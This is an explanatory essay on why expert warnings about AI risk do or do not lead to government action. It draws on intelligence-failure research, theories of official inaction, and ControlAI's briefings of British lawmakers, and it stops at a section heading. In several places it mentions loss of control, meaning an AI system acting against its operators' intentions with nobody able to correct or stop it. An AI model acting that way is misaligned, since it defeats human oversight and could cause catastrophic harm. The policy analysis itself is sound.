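# How Expert Warnings about AI Risk Become Government Action, and What Institutional Mandates Change

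## What an expert warning is, and the steps between warning and action

An expert warning is a statement by people with relevant knowledge that a harm is likely enough to call for a decision now. Governments receive warnings about wars, epidemics, unsafe products and, in recent years, the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Some lead to a law or an order, but many lead to nothing, sometimes even when the officials who heard them thought they were correct. Research on why warnings fail to produce action comes mainly from the study of conflict prevention and the study of intelligence failures, which developed from work on surprise attacks such as Pearl Harbor.

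The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run a small company called Gladstone AI, began briefing American officials on AI risk in 2021. By their account in TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, published in March 2024, officials at many of the earliest briefings agreed that the risks were significant but said the matter belonged to another team or department. If their account is right, these officials believed the warning but lacked, or said they lacked, a mandate, meaning a responsibility that a statute, order or charter assigns to an office. Whether a mandate would have changed the outcome depends on the other steps at which a warning can fail.

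### Warnings, forecasts, recommendations and requests

A warning combines a forecast, which gives the probability of an event, with a judgement that the probability is high enough to act on. Suppose a precaution costs C and prevents a loss L that would otherwise occur with probability p. On average, the precaution is worth taking when p × L exceeds C, or when p exceeds C/L. If the loss is a thousand times the cost of the precaution, any probability above one in a thousand is enough. A forecaster estimates only p, but someone who issues a warning also makes a claim about C and L. Technical expertise can only partly settle that claim, because how burdensome a precaution is and how much a loss matters are partly political questions. An official can therefore consistently accept an expert's probability and reject the warning.

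The word "now" in the definition implies that the expert thinks the time lost by waiting would matter more than the information gained. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which uses decision analysis to re-examine Pearl Harbor, describes an intelligence analyst who has seen some signs of a coming attack. She can alert her superior at once or wait until she knows more. As signals arrive, she revises the probabilities of the possible scenarios and judges how fast the crisis is moving. Waiting gives her more information but leaves less time for anyone to respond.

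How much a warning specifies also varies. Davis's *Strategic Warning*, a paper from the CIA's Sherman Kent Center after the attacks of 11 September 2001, separates tactical from strategic warning. Tactical warning is meant to detect and stop a specific incident. Strategic warning describes a danger in broader terms, so that policymakers can decide how well prepared to be in general. Gladstone's warning is strategic. It names kinds of catastrophe but gives no date, place or attacker, so an official who receives it has no obvious deadline for a decision.

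Recommendations are separate from warnings, though experts usually deliver both in the same document. In Gladstone's report for the State Department, the Harrises and Mark Beall warned of catastrophe and recommended that Congress ban training AI models with more than a certain amount of computing power. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, told TIME that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt that proposal. His objection was to the recommendation, and a reader could share it while fully accepting the warning.

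The same report asked for federal funding of "alignment" research, which seeks to make advanced AI safer, and for heavy spending on educating officials about the technology. Gladstone's own business is giving technical briefings to government employees. This gives a sceptical official a reason to discount the warning, even though it doesn't make the warning false. Experts who want the danger judged on its merits would do well to keep funding requests separate from their warnings.

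### What the AI warnings claim, and who gives them

Gladstone's report sorts the danger into two categories that recur throughout the debate. Weaponization is the use of AI systems to design or carry out catastrophic biological, chemical or cyber attacks, or to direct swarms of robots as new kinds of weapon. Loss of control is the risk that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and nobody can correct or stop it. The Harrises and Beall wrote that there was reason to believe advanced systems might be uncontrollable if built with current techniques. They thought competition made both dangers worse, because the first company to reach human-level AI could expect most of the profit, which gave companies a reason to put speed ahead of safety.

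A warning that AI could help someone build a chemical or biological weapon can go to government officials who already work on those weapons, but there is no such established group of officials to receive a warning about loss of control.

Much of the relevant knowledge sits inside the companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Gladstone spoke with more than 200 people, including government employees, outside experts and staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. It reported that many safety workers at the leading companies worried about the incentives driving their executives. An official who wants to check a warning about AI therefore has to rely in part on people whose employers have a stake in the answer. By 2026, policy scholars were also routinely studying AI risk. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan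 Riekhof and Lin, 2026), a Hoover Institution essay, lists AI alongside bioengineering, quantum technologies, energy and space as a source of "uncharted risks".

### The steps

Eight things have to go right for an expert's statement to lead to a change in the world. The sixth involves legal authority, which is the power to require, forbid, license or punish something by law.

| Step | What has to happen | How it can fail |
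|---|---|---|
| Delivery | The warning reaches someone in government who could use it. | Secrecy, rivalry or sheer volume keeps it from the people who need it. |
| Understanding | The recipient grasps what harm the expert expects, and why. | The official mistakes it for a smaller problem that is already familiar. |
| Belief | The recipient thinks the claim true, or likely enough to matter. | Earlier false alarms have cost the expert credibility. |
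| Priority | The matter rises above other business. | Something with a nearer deadline wins every week. |
| Ownership | An office takes the problem on. | Each office assumes that another has it. |
| Power | That office has, or can obtain, a legal authority that fits the problem. | The office may study the danger but cannot require anything of those who create it. |
| Decision | Someone with the right to decide chooses a course. | Officials postpone the choice, or disagree until it no longer matters. |
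| Execution | Staff carry the decision out. | The order exists and nobody has the people, money or access to apply it. |

Historical examples of most of these are easy to find. For belief, the political scientist Richard Betts gives one from the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973 in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978). The Israeli command had rated an attack as more probable in May of that year than it did in October, but none came in May. The chief of staff, General Elazar, complained afterwards that he could no longer argue effectively against his intelligence officers, and so he failed to persuade his colleagues in October, when he was right. For delivery and priority, Betts cites his own experience as a junior member of the National Security Council staff, when he never had time to read all the intelligence analyses that bore on his work.

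The economist Thomas Schelling gave a classic description of the failure of ownership in his foreword to a 1962 history of Pearl Harbor. He counted among the sources of surprise the contingencies that "everyone assumes somebody else is taking care of" (reproduced in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018). He also listed procrastination, decisions prolonged by internal disagreement, and people's inability to rise to an occasion until they are sure it has come, by which time it is usually too late.

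A warning that must pass eight steps will often fail even if each step is likely to succeed. If it had an 80 percent chance at each step, and the chances were independent, it would pass all eight about 17 percent of the time. At 90 percent a step, it would pass about 43 percent of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, and the chances are clearly not independent, since an official who believes a warning will push harder for someone to own it. Still, they suggest that a mandate assigning ownership helps most when ownership is the weak step. If the other seven steps each have a 90 percent chance and ownership has 10 percent, a warning succeeds about once in twenty attempts, and raising ownership to 90 percent makes success nine times as likely. If ownership is already at 90 percent and belief is the weak step, a new mandate adds almost nothing.

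Betts would object to putting the steps in a fixed order, because he argued that analysis and decision affect each other. In his account, leaders' preferences shape what analysts look for and how they write it up, and a correct estimate may circulate for months among people who have already made up their minds. An office without power may also have little reason to study a danger closely, so a gap at the sixth step can weaken the second. The list is most useful for finding where a particular warning stopped, which can be in more than one place.

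### Degrees of action

"Action" is as loose a word as "warning". Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argues against sorting intelligence warnings into plain successes and failures, and government responses call for grading too. They run along a scale:

1. A public statement, in which an official acknowledges the danger.
2. A study, in which an office spends money or staff time to learn more.
3. A voluntary scheme, which companies may join or leave without legal penalty.
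4. A binding rule, which the law obliges them to follow.
5. Enforcement, in which the government applies the rule to a particular party, by refusing a licence, for instance, or imposing a fine.

The State Department's bureau for nonproliferation reached the second point in October 2022, when it invited bids for a report that could inform a decision on whether to add AI to the risks it monitored. TIME asked the department what it had decided and received no answer. A study like this may be the first stage of something larger or may take the place of a decision, and outsiders can't tell which for a long time.

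The scale measures how far a government has committed itself in law, not how much safer anyone is. A voluntary test that every company takes could do more good than a rule that no one enforces. Binding rules also vary widely in how much they require. Allen described US policy in early 2024 as setting computing thresholds above which extra monitoring and regulatory requirements applied. Gladstone's proposed ban on training above a threshold would have been at the same point on the scale but required far more. Governments can also skip points on the scale, going straight from silence to an enforceable order.

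### The research on warning and response

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of military intelligence at the RAND Corporation, asked why the United States failed to expect the attack of 7 December 1941 even though it had been reading secret Japanese messages through a programme known as MAGIC. She distinguished signals, the pieces of evidence that point to what an enemy will do, from noise, the much larger mass of information that is irrelevant or points elsewhere. She concluded that the United States had the signals but failed to pick them out from the noise.

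CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor* explains how that happened. No person or agency ever had all the signals at once. The few officials who saw the MAGIC messages saw them only briefly, and each assumed the others would read them the same way. News from the Pacific competed in Washington with news of the war in Europe. Alerts in June, July and October of 1941 had already passed. Planners' last estimates of where Japan might strike did not include Pearl Harbor. Schelling's foreword, quoted in Stanford University Press' *Pearl Harbor*, called this a "poverty of expectations", a fixation on familiar dangers rather than likely ones.

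*Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski 2009) quotes Wohlstetter's finding that the signals before Pearl Harbor, which look unmistakable in hindsight, were ambiguous at the time, and that some were even inconsistent with an attack on Hawaii. She concluded that certainty would never arrive and that plans had to work without it. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple 2024) applies the point to military planning, using Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Arab-Israeli war to argue that a government that plans on an unambiguous warning may never get one.

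L. B. Kirkpatrick, who reviewed the book for the CIA, admired it but thought it too gloomy. The attack had exposed the lack of any system for bringing intelligence together, and he thought postwar reforms had largely fixed that. Betts, writing sixteen years after Wohlstetter, denied that reorganization could do so much. He argued that evidence stays ambiguous, judgement stays ambivalent, and reforms decay. In his notes, he listed changes that reformers proposed for Israel after the 1973 war, including a special intelligence adviser to the prime minister, a stronger research department in the foreign ministry and a central evaluation unit. Beside each proposal he put the American body or practice that already corresponded to it, and he then pointed to a congressional report on how American intelligence had itself failed in 1973.

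Betts blamed major failures mainly on leaders, who often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. He cited an October 1964 memorandum on Vietnam by George Ball, a senior State Department official, which a magazine later printed as "The Prophecy the President Rejected". But dismissing a warning is usually the right decision, which makes the habit hard to change. Betts repeated a story about a researcher at the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950 who denied every prediction of war that the worriers brought him and was wrong only twice. Analysts can also appear wrong because their warning worked, as when an attacker learns that he has lost surprise and calls off the attack. Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, draws from Betts a paradox that still occupies the field, which is that failures are inevitable even though accurate signals are always present before a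 major one.

In *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (1997), a report for the Carnegie Corporation of New York, Alexander George and Jane Holl studied crises that develop slowly enough for outsiders to intervene. Specialists agreed that preventive action needs early warning. George and Holl argued that the difficulty lay in the gap between having a warning and responding to it. Forecasters of political crises have since become much more accurate but still complain that decision makers neglect their work, as one would expect if the difficulty arises after the warning is delivered.

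Wohlstetter, Betts, and George and Holl disagree about the step at which warnings stop and about what can be done. Wohlstetter's account applies mostly to delivery and understanding, and Betts's to belief and decision. The phrase "missed opportunities" in George and Holl's title implies that governments could have done better, whereas Betts expected failure to recur under any arrangement. He had already disputed "multiple advocacy", a remedy George proposed in 1972 in which a leader hears advisers of roughly equal power and information argue opposing cases. Betts argued that such equality can rarely be designed, and that where it exists it strengthens mistaken arguments as well as sound ones. Multiple advocacy also leaves non-expert leaders to judge between experts who disagree, which is awkward for an official hearing rival views on loss of control of AI.

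Betts's argument is a reason not to expect too much from a mandate, since he included organizational consolidation among the remedies that are impractical or create new problems. But in the cases he studied, someone was already responsible for the threat. In 1941 the Army and Navy were responsible for defending Hawaii and had forces there to do it, but the warning failed before it reached the people who could have used it. The officials in Gladstone's account heard the warning, accepted it and said that it was not theirs to handle. Pearl Harbor is good evidence that responsibility and power are not enough, but it is much weaker evidence about a danger that no office is responsible for.

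## Why officials who accept a warning may still not act

An official who tells an expert that a danger is real but belongs to another department may be right, or may just want to end the meeting politely. Political scientists have traced inaction to officials' limited attention, their fear of blame and their doubts about whoever is giving the warning. People who work on AI policy add disagreement among experts, pressure from industry, the race with China and the lack of any office in charge. These explanations imply different conditions for government action, so what governments have done about AI since 2021 can help distinguish between them. The officials who waited may also have been right to do so.

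### Scarce attention

The political scientist John Kingdon described policymaking as three mostly separate streams. People define conditions as problems in the first, specialists work out solutions in the second, and the third consists of elections, public mood and changes of government. Policy changes when the streams meet, during a "policy window". In 1993, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones called the resulting pattern over decades "punctuated equilibrium", in which a policy hardly changes for a long time and then changes a great deal in a short burst. Officials can follow only a few subjects at once, so they leave small signs of trouble unanswered until something forces everyone to pay attention.

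Dean Ball, who drafted the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in 2025, described how little time White House officials have in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview he gave after leaving the White House. He said the chief of staff's time horizon was about ten days. He also recalled having two hours to approve recommendations in memos that left out the background he needed to judge them. A warning about a catastrophe some years away does not fit easily into such a schedule, even if the official believes it. Ball found that agencies carried out the parts of executive orders that had deadlines, and that an event at which the president was due to speak was even more effective. The problem is worse for governments with fewer resources. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026), a study of AI policy in Africa, concludes that governments with urgent needs in health, education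 and energy may reasonably postpone work on AI safety.

If attention is the main constraint, the timing of a warning should matter more than its content, and the same claims should fail for years and then suddenly succeed. AI policy roughly fits this pattern. *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024), by the policy researcher Leicht, describes the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 as opening a window for people worried about frontier AI to influence policy. The Harris brothers had been giving their briefings since 2021. The next two years brought an executive order from President Biden, the European Union's AI Act and government institutes for AI safety. By June 2026 governments had turned their attention to the prospect of AI finding and exploiting software flaws on a large scale, and President Trump signed an order on the cybersecurity of frontier AI, according to *AI risks are here*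 (2026) from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

A small group of officials can evidently take a first step without public attention. The State Department's nonproliferation bureau commissioned its study of AI risk in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out. A study requires much less public attention than a law, however. The statistical analysis in *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape* compared press coverage, internet searches and regulation, but could not determine whether attention leads to rules or whether laws, news and new capabilities rise together.

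gabsherm's *The Pre-Positioning Problem* concludes from Kingdon's work that policy windows favour people who have a proposal ready. Leicht's *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* advised reformers to prepare for the period just after the November 2026 US midterms and to pass something before the next primaries. Democrats won control of Congress in those midterms.

### Disagreement among experts

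In a June 2024 statement to The Washington Times (2024) about Gladstone's work, the State Department cited "differing views in the AI community on the nature and urgency of risk". An official without technical training has no obvious way to settle such a dispute. Omaar (2023), an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, told senators that experts disagreed about the danger of human-level AI and that policymakers could not know which side was right. She recalled the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists had encouraged this fear with a paper that called future colliders "black hole factories", but no such disaster occurred.

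Omaar proposed an institute, modelled on the one that searches for extraterrestrial life, to define human-level AI, test for it and prepare a response, so she did not conclude that officials should ignore AI risk. Disagreement among experts justifies inaction only if it lowers the probability of a catastrophe far enough. Suppose half the experts put that probability at 10 percent, the other half put it at zero, and an official has no reason to favour either group. The official's estimate should be about 5 percent. If the loss would be a thousand times the cost of a precaution, a probability of 0.1 percent is enough to justify the precaution, and the official's estimate is fifty times that.

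Experts were still divided in 2026, but much of the argument had moved from whether severe harm was possible to what that possibility justified. In June, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) listed cyber attacks, biological misuse, autonomy and alignment among the concerns that AI systems were beginning to raise. It also reported early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. Two months earlier, *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, accepted that AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, perhaps within ten years. But it argued that no one could yet tell whether the benefits or the risks would be larger, and preferred the rule of thumb that new technologies usually do more good than harm. Others want government to do even less. The libertarian writer Adam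 Thierer, whom Winter and Bullock cite, would have it enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards.

Officials may not act even where experts agree. Almost everyone supports more testing of frontier models, and Winter and Bullock could find hardly any public opposition to it. OpenAI has asked for a larger role for CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests models by agreement with their developers, and the AI Action Plan has a section on evaluation. Yet Congress has treated a bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal to create a federal testing regime as a political message with no serious chance of passing. This may be partly because people who agree in principle often disagree about details. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with foreign rules, notes that disputes over definitions and scope have often held up legislation.

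### Uneven blame

Weaver's *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) argues that politicians try harder to avoid blame for unpopular actions than to win credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. They therefore keep awkward subjects off the agenda, look for scapegoats and shift responsibility to others. Civil servants have similar reasons for caution. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants* describes work in which Poul Nielsen and Don Moynihan gave elected officials data on the performance of public services. The officials became more willing to hold bureaucrats responsible, but only when the data showed poor results.

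When an official takes a precaution, companies complain and money is spent right away. If no harm follows, critics call the warning a false alarm, even when the precaution prevented the harm. An official who does nothing is blamed only if disaster comes and people connect it to that decision, perhaps years later, after the official has changed jobs.

Suppose that acting harms an official's reputation or career by an amount *a*, whatever happens afterwards. Not acting does harm *m*, but only if the disaster occurs, which has probability *p*, and people then blame this official for failing to act, which has probability *t*. Self-interest favours acting only when *p* × *t* × *m* is greater than *a*. If *m* is twenty times *a*, an official who is certain to be blamed would act when the probability of disaster is above 5 percent. With a 10 percent chance of blame, that threshold rises to 50 percent,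 and with a 5 percent chance the official would never act. This calculation leaves out the public's losses. A mandate could change the result by raising *t*.

There is some evidence that voters create this incentive. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared American disaster spending with election returns. It found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one, although it estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about fifteen dollars of later damage. But politicians may also misjudge voters. 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of research from 2022, reports that people support preparedness more than legislators think they do, so some officials may be holding back because they wrongly expect voters to punish them.

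Applied to AI, the theory implies that officials will favour steps that look responsible but commit them to little. The State Department appeared to do this when it paid for a study, then called the result "just one of many sources" it might use. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) distinguish avoiding blame in advance from reacting to it once it arrives, and declining to take ownership of a problem is a good way to avoid blame in advance. But an honest official who was unsure what to do might also have commissioned a study and read other sources, so the department's conduct is weak evidence of its motive.

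Politicians may now face more blame for failing to act on AI. In NBC's November 2026 exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would harm society more than it helped (NDTV Profit, *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*). Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law on frontier AI, said after the elections that an alliance with the worst parts of the industry was "kryptonite for a campaign" (interview in Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). But much of the voters' anger was about data centres, an issue that shaped key races, according to Chow (2026) in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. Ball had predicted in 2025 that hostility to AI would lead to local campaigns against data centres and not to new regulation. A politician who wants to avoid blame can respond to those campaigns without doing anything about the risk of losing control of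 AI.

### Distrust of the messenger

Earlier false alarms can damage an expert's credibility, as General Elazar found in 1973. Leicht thinks this has already happened with AI. To make the danger vivid, advocates told policymakers that AI could help people create pathogens, and some officials came away believing the threat was more urgent than it was. When later evidence suggested that the risk from the models of that time was limited, the advocates lost credibility. He wrote that policy organizations had usually hedged their claims carefully, but the hedges disappeared in short meetings and press reports.

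Other critics object to the source of the warnings. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, published the week Gladstone's report came out in 2024, claimed that followers of effective altruism, a movement to do as much good as possible using evidence, were steering American AI policy. It cited $25 million from the charity Open Philanthropy to the RAND Corporation, which had helped shape Biden's executive order. It also noted that Edouard Harris had posted for years on LessWrong, an online forum it associated with the movement. VentureBeat added that Mark Beall, the report's third author, had left Gladstone and, on the day the report appeared, launched a political fund to campaign on AI safety. Jeremie Harris replied that Gladstone had accepted no outside funding, had played no part in the timing of Beall's launch and had served the State Department as a neutral source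 of analysis.

Some people also suspect that AI companies warn of danger because they stand to gain from doing so. Leicht recalled that when safety advocates and leading developers both favoured strict testing requirements, opponents called the proposals regulatory capture, meaning that large companies were using the rules for their own benefit. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* raises a different complaint, that talk of existential risk draws effort away from enforcing the laws that already apply to these companies.

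Interested parties fund reassurances about AI as well as warnings, so funding alone is a poor reason to discount a warning. In the 2026 elections, Public First, whose backers include Anthropic's co-founder Dario Amodei, spent more than $63 million in support of stricter rules. Leading the Future, which wants lighter federal regulation and whose donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, spent at least $54 million. Meanwhile, OpenAI was publishing its own warning. An official who ignored everyone with a stake would have few knowledgeable people to consult. A better test is whom a proposed rule would burden, since a company that asks for rules that burden it more than its rivals is harder to accuse of seeking advantage.

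If distrust were the obstacle, officials would reject a claim but accept it from someone they trusted more. The officials in Gladstone's account said they agreed, so unless they were only being polite, distrust did not stop them. Distrust may matter more elsewhere. *Warning about War*, a study of warnings about foreign conflicts by Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto, lists six main influences on whether a warning persuades, including the credibility of warners inside government and a small group of capable outsiders. Similarly, Leicht proposed building up government AI safety institutes because he expected their recommendations to carry weight when the next policy window opened.

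### Industry opposition and the race with China

Companies can oppose a rule openly or make politicians afraid to propose it. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing Bores in a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, said the aim was to "intimidate" lawmakers out of acting on AI safety, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

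The election results are poor evidence of how well this intimidation works. Bores lost, but Public First spent $15 million supporting him, nearly twice what his opponents' backers spent. Two others who wrote state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won seats in Congress. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates and 41 won, but many of them were in safe seats. If intimidation works, its main effect is to stop legislators from introducing bills, which election results don't measure.

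A proposal can fail even when the companies it affects do not oppose it. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, proposed that developers of the most advanced models report their safety test results and security measures. Winter and Bullock estimate that this would have meant about five companies each sending an email every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes, but none of the companies affected objected to the basic idea. Some conservatives objected to the legal basis, a statute for defence production, and the government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that cooperation on AI safety needs decades of commitment, while political systems work on much shorter timescales, and gives this episode as an example.

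The fear of falling behind China puts pressure on officials, and it is also an argument against restricting AI. If democracies restrict AI research while authoritarian states continue it, the restrictions may not make a catastrophe less likely, and could leave worse governments in control of the technology. Winter and Bullock use this argument against strict early rules. It also fits how the federal government has treated AI. American Action Forum, a policy institute, noted that Congress passed no major AI law in 2025, while the Trump administration issued executive actions that presented AI as a matter of national competitiveness.

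Edouard Harris told The Washington Times that the American lead was an illusion, because China was routinely stealing what American companies developed. If he is right, going faster without better security helps China as well as the United States. To protect their sources, he and his brother did not say which companies had which weaknesses, so outsiders could not check the claim. Even so, officials who oppose rules that slow American companies because they fear China have the same reason to support rules that stop others from copying those companies' models.

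### No one in charge

Modern governments give most problems to more than one office. Ball explained that any agency with a stake in a subject ("equities" in Washington) can claim a part in the decision, and that AI affects nearly all agencies. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, where he worked, had no budget to hand out and no formal power over agencies. In its 2024 statement, the State Department promised to keep working "within the interagency", the usual term for this consultation. The process leaves it unclear who has to decide, though it may be a sensible way to combine expertise.

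Responsibility can also be unclear outside government. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists deciding who is best placed to reduce each risk among policymakers' difficulties, since control is split among cloud providers, model developers and the sites that host models. Policymakers also have little information about how developers test and monitor their systems.

If officials fail to act because no one is responsible, they should agree with the warning and then point to someone else, which is what the Harrises say they did. Under the formula for blame, this can happen without bad faith. When ten offices share a problem equally, each can expect about a tenth of the blame for ignoring it, so the probability at which acting becomes worthwhile for any of them rises accordingly. Adding offices can make matters worse. Ball imagined a White House with separate teams for biotechnology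 and biosecurity, and supposed that they would spend much of their time fighting over which subject was which.

The Harrises' story is still one side's account. An official who disbelieved them or feared the companies could have given the same answer because it was the least awkward one available.

### The case for waiting

Officials who do nothing may be making the right decision, because the evidence about the most severe risks is uncertain and governments have a poor record of predicting technology. Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that personal computers made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading model from a base model whose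 final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier research and failed attempts, but the bill's threshold would probably still have been too high to cover the model. Such mistakes last because legislatures find it hard to reopen a law and companies adapt to it.

Early safety rules are also a political liability. Leicht pointed out that their burdens are immediate and their benefits come later, so they create organized opponents and few grateful voters. After the fight over SB 1047, the opponents knew one another and would organize faster next time.

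Waiting can be better than acting at once if a clear sign of danger is likely to come in time. Suppose a precaution costs 2, a catastrophe would cost 100, and its probability is 5 percent. Acting now costs 2, while never acting costs 5 on average. The government could also wait and act only if it sees the sign. If the sign is certain to come in time, waiting costs 0.1 on average, because the government pays for the precaution only in the one case in twenty where it is needed. The average cost rises to about 0.6 if the sign has a 90 percent chance of coming in time, and to about 2.6 if the chance is 50 percent. In this example, waiting is better than acting now if the chance of a timely sign is above about 61 percent.

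The dispute is therefore largely about whether a clear sign will come early enough to be useful. Wohlstetter's findings about the signals before Pearl Harbor give reason to doubt that it will. Leicht conceded that his advice to wait is less persuasive if AI capabilities jump suddenly, without smaller accidents first.

Winter and Bullock accept most of the case against early rules but still oppose doing nothing. A government needs years to recruit experts, set up secure testing and draft flexible legal powers. If it starts only when the danger is obvious, it will probably be too late to respond in proportion. They would therefore postpone detailed restrictions and begin at once on reporting requirements, protection for whistleblowers, testing and hiring. Security is the clearest example of a measure that becomes less useful with delay. A company can withhold a model that turns out to be dangerous,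 but this achieves little if a foreign government has already copied it.

Under Winter and Bullock's plan, an agency may look for reasons to use its new powers, and a government may turn them on its opponents. Because of the second risk, Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers out of their proposals, citing the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic as an example of how officials can misuse such powers. They are less cautious about money, arguing that a measure with a 95 percent chance of being useless would still be worth its cost, given what is at stake. An official could reply that any department trying to prevent a large enough catastrophe can justify its budget the same way.

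### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation implies that something different would make an official act, and experts can use these differences to find out which explanation applies to the official they are warning.

| Explanation | What would count as evidence for it | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce attention | The official acts once there is a deadline or a crisis, with no new evidence. | A dated decision and a proposal ready in advance. |
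| Expert disagreement | The official can name a finding that would settle the matter. | Tests whose results both sides agree to accept. |
| Uneven blame | The official agrees in private but won't put it in writing. | A record of who received the warning and what they decided. |
| Distrust of the messenger | The official accepts the same claim from another source. | Confirmation by people with no stake in the answer. |
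| Industry opposition or China | Measures that cost companies little go through, and costly ones fail. | Measures that protect the national lead, or political support to match the industry's. |
| No one in charge | The official passes the warning on, and no office accepts it. | An assigned responsibility, with the power to use it. |
| A reasoned choice to wait | The official can say what would end the wait, and prepares for it. | Agreement in advance on the sign that would trigger action. |

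The State Department's 2024 statement mentioned both disagreement among experts and the interagency process, and either could have been the real obstacle. To find out which, someone could have asked the department what evidence would change its view and which office would then act. An official who is unconvinced but can say what evidence would change their mind needs better evidence. A new mandate would give that official a responsibility but no reason to use it. If an official instead says that another office is responsible, the expert can go there. But if that office refers the expert to a third, more evidence is unlikely to help, because nobody who has seen it has the job of acting on it.

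The fault may also lie with the warner. In King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded*, Meyer said that his study challenged the habit of blaming decision makers for being unreceptive or lacking political will, because some warnings are much more persuasive than others. Until someone asks for a specific decision, it may be impossible to tell whether an official who agreed with a vague warning was only being polite or believes it but has no power to act.

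## What has happened when officials were briefed

In late 2024 ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities), began briefing British lawmakers on the risk that AI could cause human extinction. It asked each to sign a public statement. A politician risks almost nothing by agreeing with a visitor in private, but opponents and journalists can bring up a signature years later. ControlAI's results are therefore better evidence of what lawmakers believe than the Harris brothers' story of officials who agreed and sent them elsewhere. However, most of the figures come from the campaign itself.

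### ControlAI's numbers

García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, described her first months as a policy adviser to the campaign. By mid-May 2025 she had met more than 70 lawmakers, split fairly evenly between the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Her follow-up, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, covers the period to February 2026. Andrea (2026), the founder of ControlAI, published totals that also include other countries. lgonza (2026), in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, compared the British campaign with eight others.

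| Up to | Briefings | UK lawmakers who had signed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Over 70 UK lawmakers | About a third of those met | García Martínez |
| January 2026 | Over 200 lawmakers in all countries | Over 110 | Andrea |
| February 2026 | 126 first meetings with UK lawmakers and 14 with their staff alone | Over 100 | García Martínez |
| March 2026 | 279 lawmakers in all countries, and over 90 US congressional offices | No new figure | Andrea |
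| May 2026 | Over 160 UK meetings | 125 | lgonza |

No outsider has audited these numbers. lgonza took them from ControlAI's reports, website and staff, and discloses a conflict of interest as a member of a group that works with ControlAI. Of the 125 legislators who had signed by May 2026, 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. The other 93 were split almost equally between the House of Commons and the House of Lords, so about 46 were MPs, or 7 percent of the Commons.

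The success rate rose from one in three in the first account to roughly one in two in the later ones. lgonza explains that the later rate, 48.5 percent, covers only lawmakers who did not already support the campaign before the meeting. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures. This rough estimate implies that more than a third of the signatories signed by email or before anyone briefed them.

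García Martínez wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading faster and faster because supporters had begun introducing her to colleagues, but new signatures had slowed. Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI* reported more than 100 supporters in December 2025, about a year after the campaign started. Fewer than 25 joined in the next five months. By then, however, ControlAI was also asking supporters to speak in debates and to back a ban on superintelligence, and a count of signatures doesn't measure that work.

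The statement's wording also makes it easier to sign. On extinction, it only reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk from AI a global priority. A lawmaker who thought extinction very unlikely could honestly sign it, though García Martínez treats a signature as an acknowledgement of the risk. The statement adds that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and it asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. Pressing a government to keep an existing promise is easier than demanding something new.

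When García Martínez first showed the text to MPs and their staff, they told her that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". According to lgonza, when the campaign began, only one sitting legislator in the world, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed anything similar.

### What lawmakers knew, doubted and asked for

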